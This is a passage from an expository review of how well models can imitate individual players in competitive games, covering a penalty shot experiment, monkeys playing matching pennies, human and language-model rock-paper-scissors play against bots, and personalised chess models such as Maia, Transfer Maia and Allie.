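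McDonald and colleagues estimated the best moment for the shooter's last change of direction from results instead of geometry. For each of the three goalies (the two people and the program), they fitted another Gaussian process that predicts the shooter's chance of winning if they change direction now and then never again. High and low scorers had similar chances over the course of a trial, but high scorers tended to make their last change when the chance was high, and low scorers when it was relatively low. Participants whose last changes were further from the best time, on average, tended to win less, with a correlation of −0.48 for each human goalie and −0.30 for the program.

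So if a simulated expert made its last turn a tenth of a second late, it might win noticeably less often than the real player even though its paths looked fine on a plot. The AUC would hardly change, because the last turn is only one of about four in a trial and counts no more than the others.

### Sensitivity to each goalie

To find out whether participants responded differently to the two goalies, McDonald and colleagues calculated how much f would change if the bar were in a slightly different position or moving slightly faster. They squared this slope and scaled it by the model's uncertainty to get a measure of sensitivity. About 71% of participants were more sensitive to the same goalie both early and late in the trial, the human for some and the program for others. About half would do so by chance if the early and late results were unrelated and participants were evenly divided between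 the goalies.

Simpler statistics may not show differences of this kind. In their 2018 paper, McDonald and colleagues describe a participant who changed direction about equally often against both goalies but was more sensitive to one of them. They also found that the difference between sensitivity to the human and sensitivity to the program was larger among people who said the human required more attention.

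It is less clear how far sensitivity is a stable trait that a copy of an individual should reproduce. In the 2018 analysis, 62% of the variation in sensitivity to the bar's position was between people. The 2019 analysis of the same 82 people found relatively little variation between people on that measure, but more on a measure that combined the bar's position and velocity.

The sensitivities are also computed from the slopes of a fitted function; nobody moved the bar to see how the shooter would respond. Because the slope is squared, a shooter who turns away from the bar can have the same sensitivity as one who follows it, even though a goalie would need to treat them differently.

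The program's random choices can be used to check the model against real responses. Its final guess did not depend on the shooter's intentions, so the recordings already contain a small intervention test. Researchers could compare what real and simulated shooters did after the bar went up with what they did after it went down. Shooters had little time to respond to this guess because it came late in the trial, but the program also followed the puck with a varying delay, which could be used to test responses earlier in the trial.

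### Movement and belief

If a participant plays differently against the two goalies, the reason could be that the goalies moved differently, or that the participant believed one was a person and the other a machine. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the goalie that moved like a person was always the one with a person's name. The researchers had promised not to deceive anyone about the opponent, so they could not swap the labels.

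| | Participant is told "human" | Participant is told "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| **Goalie moves like the human** | Human goalie | Accurate copy of the human goalie |
| **Goalie moves like the program** | Program passed off as a human | Program |

McDonald and colleagues have data for the human goalie and the program, which differ both in how they move and in what participants believe about them. A copy of the human goalie, as proposed for the monkeys, would add a third condition in which participants are truthfully told that they are playing a computer. Comparing the copy with the program would show the effect of movement, and comparing it with the human would show the effect of belief. The second comparison would need an accurate copy, as it would with the monkeys.

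McDonald, Huettel and Pearson (2019), in *Bayesian nonparametric models characterize social sensitivity in a competitive dynamic game*, analysed brain scans from 72 of the participants. The right temporoparietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other people, was more active when the screen announced the human goalie than when it announced the program, before anything had moved on that trial. This difference could reflect the belief that the opponent was human. But after a few trials, participants had seen how each goalie played, so they could also tell from the name what kind of movement to expect.

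Other researchers have separated the opponent's label from its play by deceiving participants. *Game AI Not Fun?* (Ito, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared how much people enjoy playing against human and computer opponents. Eleven deceived participants about who or what controlled the opponent. Ten of these used computer opponents and one used human opponents. The other nine studies told participants the truth, so their opponents could differ in play as well as in label, as in the penalty shot game.

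Researchers can keep the opponent's play the same by using a computer in both conditions and telling participants in one that it is a person. But the computer may not play much like a person. The result then shows how people respond to a program when they are told it is human. They could respond differently to a human's play, whether it was labeled human or computer.

Ito combined 25 comparisons from nine of the studies and found that people responded more positively to human opponents than to computers, by 0.63 standard deviations on measures of motivation, arousal and pleasure. Ito attributes this to the mere context of playing a computer. However, the five largest differences all came from two studies that used no deception, so differences in how the opponents played could have contributed. Enjoyment is also a poor guide to strategy, since someone can be bored by a program and still make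 the same moves against it as against a person.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined studies in which human and artificial partners performed equally well. In 13 studies of economic games, people's strategic choices differed between the two kinds of partner by only 0.09 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Generous and helpful behaviour differed by 0.65 standard deviations, with people less generous to artificial partners. The penalty shot game leaves no room for generosity, because one player's win is the other's loss. On this evidence, labelling the opponent as human or artificial might not by itself change the average shooter's play much.

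An average can hide changes that matter for a copy, though. If half of the participants respond more to a human and half respond more to a program, the average difference may be zero, but a model of any one of them would still need the opponent's identity as an input. People can also change how they make each choice while their overall choices stay the same. *Distributed Neural Activity Patterns during Human-to-Human Competition* reports that people playing a simplified poker game had similar overall choices, reaction times and performance against human and computer opponents, but their most recent choices influenced the next one differently.

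People may also form different beliefs about different programs. *Dissociable roles of left and right temporoparietal junction in strategic competitive interaction* suggests that people playing against a computer with a fixed strategy may not bother to work out what it infers about them. They would have more reason to do so if they thought it was learning. Language models seem to raise different expectations. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found, in a laboratory experiment with real incentives, that people treated language models differently from human opponents.

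McDonald and colleagues' code has only two values, and each stands for everything that distinguished one particular goalie from the other. If a participant faced an accurate copy of the human goalie that was labelled "Computer", the copy would move like the goalie coded 1 but have the label of the goalie coded 0. The fitted model would give a prediction for either code, but a researcher could not tell from the recordings which code to use.

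## Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors: players who change when the opponent changes

A model with an input for the opponent's identity can imitate play only against the opponents in the recordings. It also assumes that the player has a fixed way of playing against each of them, but players often change when an opponent starts to exploit them. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors are good games for studying this change. They have only two or three moves, so researchers can program an opponent to exploit one habit and see whether the player drops it.

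### Monkeys against three computer opponents

Matching pennies works like the simplest penalty game. Two players each choose one of two options at the same time. One player wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players again choose each option half the time.

Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004), in *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, trained monkeys to play this game against a computer. The monkey looked at one of two targets, left or right, and got a drop of juice if the computer had chosen the same one. The monkeys faced three programs, one after another:

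- The random program chose each target half the time, whatever the monkey did.
- The choice-tracking program looked for patterns in the monkey's choices that day, such as a preference for the right or a tendency to alternate. It used up to four previous choices.
- The reward-tracking program also looked for patterns that involved rewards, such as going back to a target that had just paid off.

When a tracking program found a significant pattern, it estimated the probability p that the monkey would choose a given target and chose that target with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it chose at random. *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game* (Soltani, Lee and Wang, 2006) gives the results for three monkeys, called C, E and F.

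| Opponent | Chose the right-hand target (C, E, F) | Chose the program's last target (C, E, F) | Won (C, E, F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70%, 90%, 33% | 67%, 51%, 57% | 50%, 50%, 49% |
| Choice-tracking | 49%, 51%, 49% | 65%, 73%, 63% | 49%, 49%, 50% |
| Reward-tracking | 49%, 49%, 47% | 55%, 53%, 57% | 48%, 47%, 48% |

Against the random program, every strategy wins half the time, so the monkeys' strong preferences for one side did not lower their win rate. These preferences almost vanished once the choice-tracking program began to exploit them.

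The monkeys were still predictable in another way, because they tended to choose the target that the program had just chosen. This meant staying after a win and switching after a loss. The choice-tracking program ignored rewards, so it did not exploit this habit, which grew stronger over many days in all three monkeys. The habit weakened when they played against the reward-tracking program.

In *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, Harré (2018) reanalysed the data, which include 28,000 to 70,000 rounds for each monkey against each tracking program. Harré measured how much information the previous round gives about the monkey's next choice. That information rose during play against the choice-tracking program and fell during play against the reward-tracking one. For one monkey it reached almost one bit, so someone who knew the previous round could have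 predicted nearly every choice. Harré doubts that the monkeys followed a win-stay-lose-switch rule, because their next choice was more closely related to the last reward than to the program's last target. In both analyses, the monkeys became more predictable against one program and less predictable against the other.

A clone that kept the habits a monkey had developed against one program would do badly against the next. Monkey E chose the right-hand target 90% of the time against the random program. If a clone kept doing this, the choice-tracking program would choose right only 10% of the time, and the clone would win by matching it in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of rounds, while the real monkey won 49%. Against the choice-tracking program, E copied the program's last target 73% of the time. A clone that did the same against the reward-tracking program would win about 39% of rounds, while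 the real monkey won 47%.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised a similar problem with economic forecasting. Economists had measured relationships in past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment, and used them to predict the effects of new government policies. Lucas argued that these relationships depended on how people had learned to behave under the old policies. New policies would change people's behaviour, and the relationships might then disappear. In a game, a new opponent can likewise change how a player behaves, so patterns in the player's past games may no longer hold.

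Suppose our recordings show a player choosing heads 60% of the time against an opponent that plays 50-50. We try to beat this player in a game where we win a point when our choices match and lose one when they differ. Against a clone that keeps playing heads with probability 0.6, choosing heads every time earns us 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points a round on average, or 20 points over 100 rounds.

The real player may notice. If they switch to 50% heads after 20 rounds, we earn 20 × 0.2 = 4 points and then nothing more on average. If they switch to 40%, we lose an average of 0.2 points in each of the remaining 80 rounds and finish with 4 − 16 = −12. We might not realise this for some time, because after 25 such rounds we would expect to be down 5 points, which is about as much as we could lose through ordinary bad luck.

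The programs that played the monkeys used a more cautious method. In our example, it would play heads only 60% of the time. This earns 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 points a round from the clone, or 4 points over 100 rounds. But if the real player switches to 40% heads, the final loss is 2.4 points instead of 12. The less we trust the clone to stay accurate, the more attractive the cautious method becomes.

As with the two clones of the penalty taker, we can't tell from the recordings how the player will react. The habit doesn't lower the player's chance of winning against a 50-50 opponent, so a player who would drop it as soon as it became a disadvantage plays the same way in the recordings as one who can't drop it.

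Some habits persist when the opponent changes. *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* reports that rats in a similar task tended to switch sides after a loss. This tendency was already common in early training, before the competitive program was introduced, and it continued afterward even though it was not the best way to play. A model fitted to a rat's choices without the competitive program could therefore have predicted this habit correctly, whereas a model of monkey E's preference for the right would have failed when the opponent changed.

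### People against fixed and adaptive bots

*Neural correlates of economic game playing* (Krueger, Grafman and McCabe, 2008) describes a follow-up in which monkeys played rock-paper-scissors against the same kinds of program and again adjusted to each one. Against the choice-tracking program, they tended to play the move that would have beaten its last move.

In *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior*, Brockbank and Vul (2024) had each participant play 300 rounds against one bot. In the first experiment, seven bots each followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, so a player who knew the rule could win about 90% of rounds, compared with a third by playing randomly.

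The four simplest bots reacted to a single previous move. For example, one usually played the move that would beat its own last move, and another copied the participant's last move. Participants won between 59% and 67% of rounds against these bots.

Two other bots reacted to the result of the last round. One repeated its last move after a win, switched to the move that beats it after a loss, and switched to the move that loses to it after a tie. People won only about 40% of rounds against these two bots. The most complicated bot based its move on both the last result and how it had last changed its move, and people won 34% of rounds against it, no better than chance.

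Against the two bots that reacted to results, people reliably beat chance only after ties, and mostly in the last 100 rounds. They had learned one part of the bot's rule and missed the rest. A clone that won 40% of rounds after every kind of result would have the right average but misrepresent what people had learned.

The second experiment used eight adaptive bots designed to exploit the participants. Each bot counted one kind of pattern in the participant's moves, predicted the most likely next move and played the move that beats it. Participants successfully changed their play when the bot counted simple patterns, such as which move they played after each of their own moves. They were much less able to remove complicated patterns from their play, and they won less than a third of rounds against the two hardest bots.

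These results suggest that the Lucas critique applies to some habits more than others. If a clone has learned that a player often repeats a move, the player may soon stop doing so once an opponent exploits the habit. The opponent may be able to keep exploiting a pattern that depends on the last two moves and the last result, because the player probably won't notice it. This might not hold for experienced players or for much longer games.

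### Searching for short programs that predict players

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to study how people learn about an opponent in this game and whether language models learn in the same way. They used 129,087 choices by 411 of Brockbank and Vul's participants. In November and December 2025, they had four language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B) play against the same 15 bots, for 90,000 choices each.

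The search looked for short Python programs that predict a player's next move. After each round, a program receives both players' moves and the reward, updates its memory and gives a probability for each possible next move. Each program has up to ten adjustable numbers, such as learning rates, which an optimiser fits to the data.

The search began with a program that always gave each move a probability of one third. A system called AlphaEvolve then repeated three steps:

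1. It showed a language model some earlier programs with their scores and asked for an improved version.
2. It fitted the new program's adjustable numbers to recorded games.
3. It scored the program on how well it predicted other games and on how simple its code was.

For each kind of player, Wang and colleagues then chose the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. They scored the programs' predictions by normalised likelihood, roughly the typical probability a program gave to the move the player made. Guessing scores 0.333, and the chosen program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491.

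The best program for human players predicted their moves about as well as a recurrent neural network did. It also outperformed a learning model from behavioural game theory, even though Wang and colleagues had extended that model to use the last two rounds.

But a likelihood score doesn't measure how much an opponent can gain. Suppose one player chooses rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10%, and another chooses rock 60%, paper 10% and scissors 30%. They are equally hard to predict, and the best reply to both is paper. If a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, paper averages 0.5 per round against the first player but 0.3 against the second, who plays scissors more often.

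#### What the programs remember about the opponent

Almost all of the chosen programs have a table of 27 values, which estimate how well each move pays after each combination of the two players' last moves. GPT OSS 120B's has just one value for each move. All of them also keep a record of the opponent's play, and these records differ more:

| Player | What the program records about the opponent |
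|---|---|
| People and GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Which move it plays after each of its own moves |
| GPT 5.1 | Which move it plays after each pair of its own moves |

Suppose a bot cycles through rock, paper and scissors. Each move makes up a third of its play, so counting how often it plays each one doesn't help predict the next. But a record of what follows each move soon shows that paper comes after rock.

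Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 also won more often than people. They found the bots' patterns sooner and did better against the bots that reacted to results, but like people, they failed against the most complicated fixed bot. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models did better because they kept larger records of the opponent. They present the programs as hypotheses that fit the data, not as proof of how people or language models decide.

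People nevertheless won around 60% of rounds against bots that cycled through the moves, which seems hard to do by only counting moves. The code of the human program suggests how they did it. Its count gives more weight to recent moves, by an amount the optimiser sets, and with enough extra weight the count mostly reflects the opponent's last move. The program also uses the count to look up values in its table, so it can learn that scissors tends to win after the opponent has played rock. The human program's memory of the opponent is therefore less limited than the table of records suggests.

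The main advantage of a readable program is that a researcher can see what it stores, work out which opponents should defeat it, and remove one part to see what changes. The code shows that the program for human players updates only the value of the move it made, while the programs for the language models also learn from what the other moves would have earned.

#### How far the tests go

Wang and colleagues checked whether the programs would win as often as the players they describe. They fed recorded games into each program one round at a time and sampled a move from its probabilities. The programs' win rates were close to the players' own, especially against fixed bots. But each program always received the real player's history, so this was a form of one-step prediction. A free-running simulation would be easy to add because the bots are programs too. Researchers could have the program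 that models human players play each bot for 300 rounds, then compare its learning curve with that of real participants.

Wang and colleagues split their data by game, so both halves probably contain games against every bot. A stricter test would fit the program to games against 14 of the bots and predict how people play against the remaining one.

They did change the game itself once, by multiplying the payoffs by ten. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash still predicted that model's moves fairly well, with a score of 0.462. But the change was small, and the test involved a language model instead of people.

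The human program also describes an average person. Most participants played only one game, so Wang and colleagues fitted one set of numbers to everybody, and the data can't show how one person's play would change against a different bot. The monkey data can show such changes within individuals, but there were only three monkeys, and all of them faced the computer opponents in the same order, so some of the changes could be due to practice.

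The human program predicted the language models less well than their own programs did, and those programs predicted humans less well than the human program did. This is a reason to be cautious about using language models in place of human participants.

### Small recurrent networks for individual players

A recurrent neural network can learn how a player uses the past without anyone writing down a rule. It keeps a few numbers, called hidden units, and updates them after every round. If hₜ stands for these numbers, aₜ for the player's choice and rₜ for the reward, then

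hₜ₊₁ = F(hₜ, aₜ, rₜ),

and the network computes the probability of each next choice from hₜ₊₁. Training finds a suitable function F.

In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) fitted such networks to the choices of individual animals and people in six reward-learning tasks. Networks with one to four hidden units often predicted choices more accurately than standard psychological models and as accurately as larger networks.

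It may seem surprising that one unit could be enough, but a player with two options can learn a lot with one number. In a learning model that Soltani and colleagues fitted to the monkeys, the number U measures the current preference for the right-hand target. The probability of choosing right is 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), which is 50% when U is 0. After each trial,

Uₜ₊₁ = αUₜ ± Δ.

The sign is plus if the monkey chose right and minus if it chose left. The step size is Δ₁ after a reward and Δ₂ after no reward. Because α is below 1, the effect of old experience fades. A network with one hidden unit can learn a rule much like this.

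Such small networks succeed in reward-learning tasks but might not work against an opponent. In a typical task, one option gives a reward more often for a while and then the other does, whatever the player has been doing. An opponent can react to the player's habits, so the player may need to remember more. In rock-paper-scissors, it takes six independent numbers to record how often an opponent plays each move after each of its own moves, and 18 to record what it plays after each pair of moves. A very small network might find a shorter summary that works nearly as well, but researchers would have to test this.

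Wang and colleagues' study doesn't show how many hidden units a recurrent network would need to copy one person. They tried 8 and 16 units and fitted a single network to everybody. It predicted people as well as the best program did, but it predicted three of the four language models less well, probably because it fitted accidental details of its training games.

### Models that include the learning rule

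One reply to the Lucas critique is to build a model that copies how the player learns. A clone that plays heads 60% of the time copies only the result of learning, which can change with the opponent. If the learning rule stays the same, a model that copies it can learn from play against a new opponent and adjust as the real player would, without a code for the opponent's identity.

The monkeys show how far this works. The learning rule with the single number U can explain why they favoured one side against the random program. A monkey that chooses right more often gets more of its rewards there, which strengthens the preference. The preference settles where this gain balances the fading of old experience:

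(1 − α)U = (P − ½)(Δ₁ + Δ₂),

where P is the probability of choosing right. A lasting preference is possible if (1 − α) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂) is below ¼, and it was for all three monkeys. For monkey C, the fitted values give a preference of about 71% for the right, and C chose right 70% of the time.

The same rule predicts that C would lose this preference against the choice-tracking program. When C favours the right, the program chooses the right less often, so choosing the left wins more often and pulls U back towards 0. C did end up choosing the two sides almost equally, which a clone with a fixed 70% preference would not have predicted.

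Monkey E's learning rule itself changed with the opponent, so the rule fitted to its play against the random program fails to predict its play against the choice-tracking program. The fitted values imply that, starting from no preference, E would repeat a choice 88% of the time after a win and 76% after a loss. Against the choice-tracking program, the reported figures imply that E repeated a choice only about 27% of the time after a loss.

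Soltani and colleagues fitted a related model to each day separately and found that the learning rates rose during play against the choice-tracking program and fell once the monkeys faced the reward-tracking program. Krueger and colleagues note in their review that a reinforcement learning model could predict the monkeys' choices but did not explain how the monkeys adapted to the different programs.

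Soltani and colleagues therefore added a second rule, which adjusts the learning rates and the amount of randomness in the choices. Every few hundred trials, the simulated monkey changes each of these settings by a small random amount δ. It then updates the setting's usual value Λ:

Λ ← Λ + ν(recent reward rate − long-term reward rate)δ,

where ν controls how fast this happens. If rewards improved after a setting went up, its usual value goes up. If they got worse, it goes down.

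They simulated 200 days of about 1,000 trials each, with the three programs in the original order. In one simulation, the habit of staying after a win and switching after a loss grew during play against the choice-tracking program and shrank soon after the reward-tracking program began, much as it had for monkey E. A second simulation with the same settings looked more like monkey C. The model can therefore predict that a monkey will become less predictable when the opponent starts to track rewards, but it is much less useful for predicting when or how much a particular monkey will change.

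They also had to limit how randomly the simulated monkey could choose. Without a limit, it could have avoided being exploited by choosing almost at random, while all three real monkeys kept some of the habit. A model that adapts only to increase its rewards may therefore become harder to exploit than the player it copies.

Data from several opponents can also help researchers find the right learning rule. Soltani and colleagues compared a rule that updates only the chosen target's value with one that updates both targets' values. Under the first rule, a loss lowers the chosen target's value but often leaves it above the other's, so the model repeats its choices more than half the time. Against the choice-tracking program, the monkeys switched after losses about as often as they stayed after wins, and they repeated their choices only about half the time overall. Only the rule that updates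 both values could match this behavior.

A model trained on varied opponents may still fail against an opponent that exploits its learning rule. Yale Daily News reported on later experiments in which Hyojung Seo, Daeyeol Lee and their colleagues programmed a computer to take advantage of the way monkeys learn from rewards and losses. The monkeys departed from this simple learning and won more by countering the computer's strategy, whereas a model that had learned only the simple rule would have kept losing.

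## Chess: a separate model for each of 400 players

In rock-paper-scissors, a short program can keep a table of what worked in each situation. This isn't possible in chess, where a typical position offers 20 or more moves and almost every position after the opening is new. But chess servers keep every move of people who have played tens of thousands of games, far more than a laboratory could record from one volunteer. Researchers have used these archives to model the typical player at each level and then adapt the model to individuals.

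### The typical player at each rating

Most chess programs choose a move by searching through possible continuations. To give people a fair game, developers usually limit how far ahead the program looks. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this makes a program play like a weaker person. They compared depth-limited versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, with human play on Lichess. These versions matched only 33% to 41% of human moves. Even those with the shallowest search matched 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones, on a scale where a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time.

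Their own program, Maia, has a neural network like AlphaZero's, but it learned from human games, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. A network receives the current position and the last six moves by each side, and gives a probability for every legal move. Maia plays the most probable move without any search. Adding a small search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because the search found good moves that people at these levels overlook.

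Each network was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on. The network for 1900-rated players matched 52.9% of moves in its own band but only 46% of moves by 1100-rated players. Even when someone made a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicted the exact move more than a quarter of the time, so these mistakes were not purely random. University of Toronto CSSLab (2020), the group behind Maia, points out that there would be no 1100-rated style to learn if weak players simply played like strong ones with more random blunders.

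Later models have raised the accuracy by about five points. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, compare them on the same 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes:

| Model | What it uses besides the current position | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (network nearest in rating) | The player's rating band and the last six moves by each side | 51.6% |
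| Maia-2 | Both players' ratings | 52.0% |
| Allie | Both ratings and all earlier moves | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | The same, plus a search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | Both ratings and the last seven positions | 57.1% |

In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that covers all ratings. Their model reaches 53.25% on their own test set, a figure that is not comparable with the 52.0% in the table. They left out earlier moves because they expected them to matter little, but Monroe and colleagues found that adding the last seven positions made Maia-3 substantially more accurate. Earlier moves can reveal a player's plans and weaknesses, so a model with no code for the player's identity may still infer something about them during a game.

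### Adapting Maia to one person

Players with the same rating still have different habits. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) made a separate model for each of 400 Lichess players who had played at least 20,000 games. They started each model as a copy of the Maia network for 1900-rated players, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 80% of one player's games.

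It hardly mattered which of the nine Maia networks a player's model started from, even for weaker players, but models that started from random weights were much worse. The models were most accurate when training could change every layer of the network. Each took about 40 minutes to train on a single graphics processor, or about 11 days for all 400.

On games kept out of training, these personal models, called Transfer Maia, matched 4 to 5 percentage points more of their player's moves than the Maia network nearest in rating. The researchers also tried the method on people who had played less:

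| Games played (at least) | Nearest Maia | Transfer Maia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Fine-tuning on the fewest games made the predictions worse. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suspect the network fitted accidental details of a small training set. Later methods, such as style vectors and Maia4All, need fewer games because players share most of one model.

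Each row of the table covers different people, so the table doesn't show how much one person's model would improve with more games. People who play 40,000 games may also have more consistent habits. Training several models on increasingly large samples of the same person's games would separate the effect of more data from the effect of consistent habits.

Memorised openings do not fully explain the gain. The researchers excluded the first ten plies of each game (a ply is one move by one player) when measuring accuracy. By ply 30, only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the player's training games, yet the personal models were still clearly ahead.

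The models also stayed accurate over time, with slightly higher accuracy on games from December 2020, about a year after the typical training game. However, the researchers had chosen players with stable ratings, so this may not hold for someone who is improving quickly.

It is less clear how much personal training would add to a newer model. Maia-3 is given only a player's rating and the recent positions, but its 57.1% accuracy is already close to Transfer Maia's best result. The two figures come from different players and positions, so they don't show that the models are equally good. Fine-tuning Maia-3 on the same 400 players would show whether personal training still adds 4 to 5 points, or adds less because the general model is already better.

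### Identifying a player from the moves

When McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran the personal models on other people's games, the models did worse than ordinary Maia. The models had therefore learned something specific to their own players, which Iqbal and colleagues did not test with their monkeys. The same comparison can identify an unknown player. The researchers ran all 400 models on a set of one person's games and chose the model that predicted the most moves. This is how often they chose the right person:

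| Number of games | All moves | Only moves after ply 10 | Only moves after ply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Guessing among 400 players would be right 0.25% of the time. Openings help a lot, because leaving out the first ten plies of each of ten games cuts the success rate from 86% to 47%. But the 55% in the last column is impressive, since almost none of those positions had appeared in training. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2022) describes a system built for identifying players, whereas Transfer Maia can do it as a by-product of predicting moves.

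Players can be identified slightly more accurately from their mistakes than from all their moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues repeated the test with only blunders, which they define as moves that lower the player's chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. The success rate rose from 98.3% to 98.9%, or two or three more players in 400, even though blunders made up only about 35% of the moves. A typical mistake must therefore reveal more about the player than a typical good move, which many other players would also have found.

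#### How a small edge adds up

Given enough moves, a model that predicts its own player only slightly better than other models do can identify that player almost every time. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of moves correctly and a wrong one predicts 50%. Over 30 moves, the right model leads by 1.5 correct predictions on average, but luck typically shifts this lead by about 4 in either direction, so the wrong model will often have more correct predictions. Over 3,000 moves, the average lead is 150, and luck typically shifts it by only about 39. This is because the average lead grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number.

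McIlroy-Young and colleagues work out how many moves are enough to identify one of n players. They assume that moves are independent, and that a wrong model predicts each move correctly with probability p, where p is at least ½, and the right model with probability p(1 + ε), so ε is the right model's relative advantage. The proof uses a threshold halfway between the two expected scores after m moves, at pm(1 + ε/2). Identification succeeds if the right model scores above this threshold and all the others score below it.

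Standard bounds on sums of random events limit how often each part can go wrong. The right model falls to the line or below with probability less than e^(−ε²m/16), and any one wrong model reaches it with probability less than e^(−ε²m/24). Adding up all the ways to fail gives a total below n·e^(−ε²m/24). To keep this under a chosen risk δ, it is enough to have

m > (24 / ε²) [ ln n + ln(1/δ) ].

For 400 players, a relative edge of 10% (55% against 50%) and 90% confidence, this gives 2,400 × (ln 400 + ln 10), or just under 20,000 moves. The paper prints ln 100 instead of ln 10, but its answer of fewer than 20,000 moves requires ln 10.

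This many moves guarantees success under the assumptions, but far fewer may be enough. The researchers' method succeeded 95% of the time with moves after ply 10 from 100 games, which is only about 3,000 moves if each game provides about 30 usable ones.

### Why identification is not imitation

Even for the players with the most games, Transfer Maia's first choice differs from the player's move 42% of the time. The models can still identify players almost perfectly, because identification only requires a player's own model to predict that player's moves better than the other 399 models do, even if it gets many of them wrong.

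Suppose one player captures with a knight 55% of the time in situations where others do so 50% of the time. A few thousand such choices would be enough to identify the player, but each new choice would still be almost as hard to predict as a coin toss.

No model could predict all of the 42%, because, as the CSSLab notes, the same person might play a different move if they saw the same position again. We can't tell how much of it is unpredictable, since most positions occur only once. But Transfer Maia's probabilities were roughly right on average. For example, players made about 70% of the moves to which it gave a probability of 70%. A clone that samples from these probabilities will therefore play the moves it rates most likely about as often as the player would, on average. The probabilities could still be too high in some kinds of position and too low in others.

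McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested their models only on predicting one move at a time in real games. A model playing its own game would soon depart from the recorded one. With a 58% chance of matching each move, and assuming matches are independent, it would match five moves in a row only about 7% of the time. Departing from the recorded game isn't in itself a failure, because the real player might have done so too. But move-matching accuracy doesn't measure whether the model's new games have the player's strength, plans and mistakes.

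### When the copy plays better than the player

Like the clone of the penalty taker, a chess clone can sample its moves or always play its most probable one, and in chess this affects how strong it is. Suppose a position has only one good move, and a player finds it 60% of the time and otherwise makes one of four mistakes, each 10% of the time. A clone that always plays its most probable move will find the good move every time, although it has learned nothing the player doesn't know.

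Maia plays above the ratings it learned from because individual players' mistakes tend to average out. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 version to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players".

Zhang and colleagues call this effect transcendence. Their model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and reached a rating of about 1500. They proved, for an idealised case, that a model sampling at a temperature of 1 can't outperform the best player in its data. A model that almost always picks its most likely move can, even when the data come from a single player, provided that the player's errors are spread at random over the possible moves. A personal clone can therefore also become stronger than the player it copies.

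They then used 100 games against a weak setting of Stockfish to examine where the improvement came from. Choosing the most probable move instead of sampling raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position. Most of this gain came from large improvements in a few positions, as we would expect if the main benefit is avoiding occasional blunders.

A model trained on players rated up to 1300 also reached about 1500, but one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger players' games were not varied enough, and they found that these players chose less varied moves in common positions. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) makes the related point that low-temperature sampling removes errors as long as they are uncorrelated.

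A copy of an individual most needs to preserve the player's recurring errors. If a player falls for the same trap 60% of the time, a clone that always plays the move it rates most likely will fall for it every time, and it will always avoid a trap that catches the player 40% of the time. The clone may play better than the player overall while exaggerating their most regular mistakes, so someone practising against it would misjudge both the player's strength and how often each mistake occurs.

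### Sampling, search and grandmasters

Sampling moves instead of always playing the model's first choice seems to be the obvious remedy, and it works well for weaker players. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, which introduced Allie, reports 7,483 games between people and several chess programs. Against people rated around 1100, Allie performed at 1134 when it sampled its moves at the opponent's level. A version that always played its first choice performed at 1799, but it was also set to imitate a 2500-rated player, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

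Against people rated around 2500, the sampling version performed at only 2136. Players who gave feedback often complained of blunders late in the game. A small chance of a blunder on each move has little effect on one-step prediction, but it adds up over a complete game. If a model blunders on 1% of moves, it will blunder at least once in about a third of 40-move games, and a strong opponent will usually punish it.

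The researchers corrected this by adding a search guided by Allie's predictions of human moves and results. The program searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. The search raised its performance rating against the 2500-rated players by almost 400 points, to 2528, but raised its move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Two versions that match human moves almost equally often can therefore play at very different strengths.

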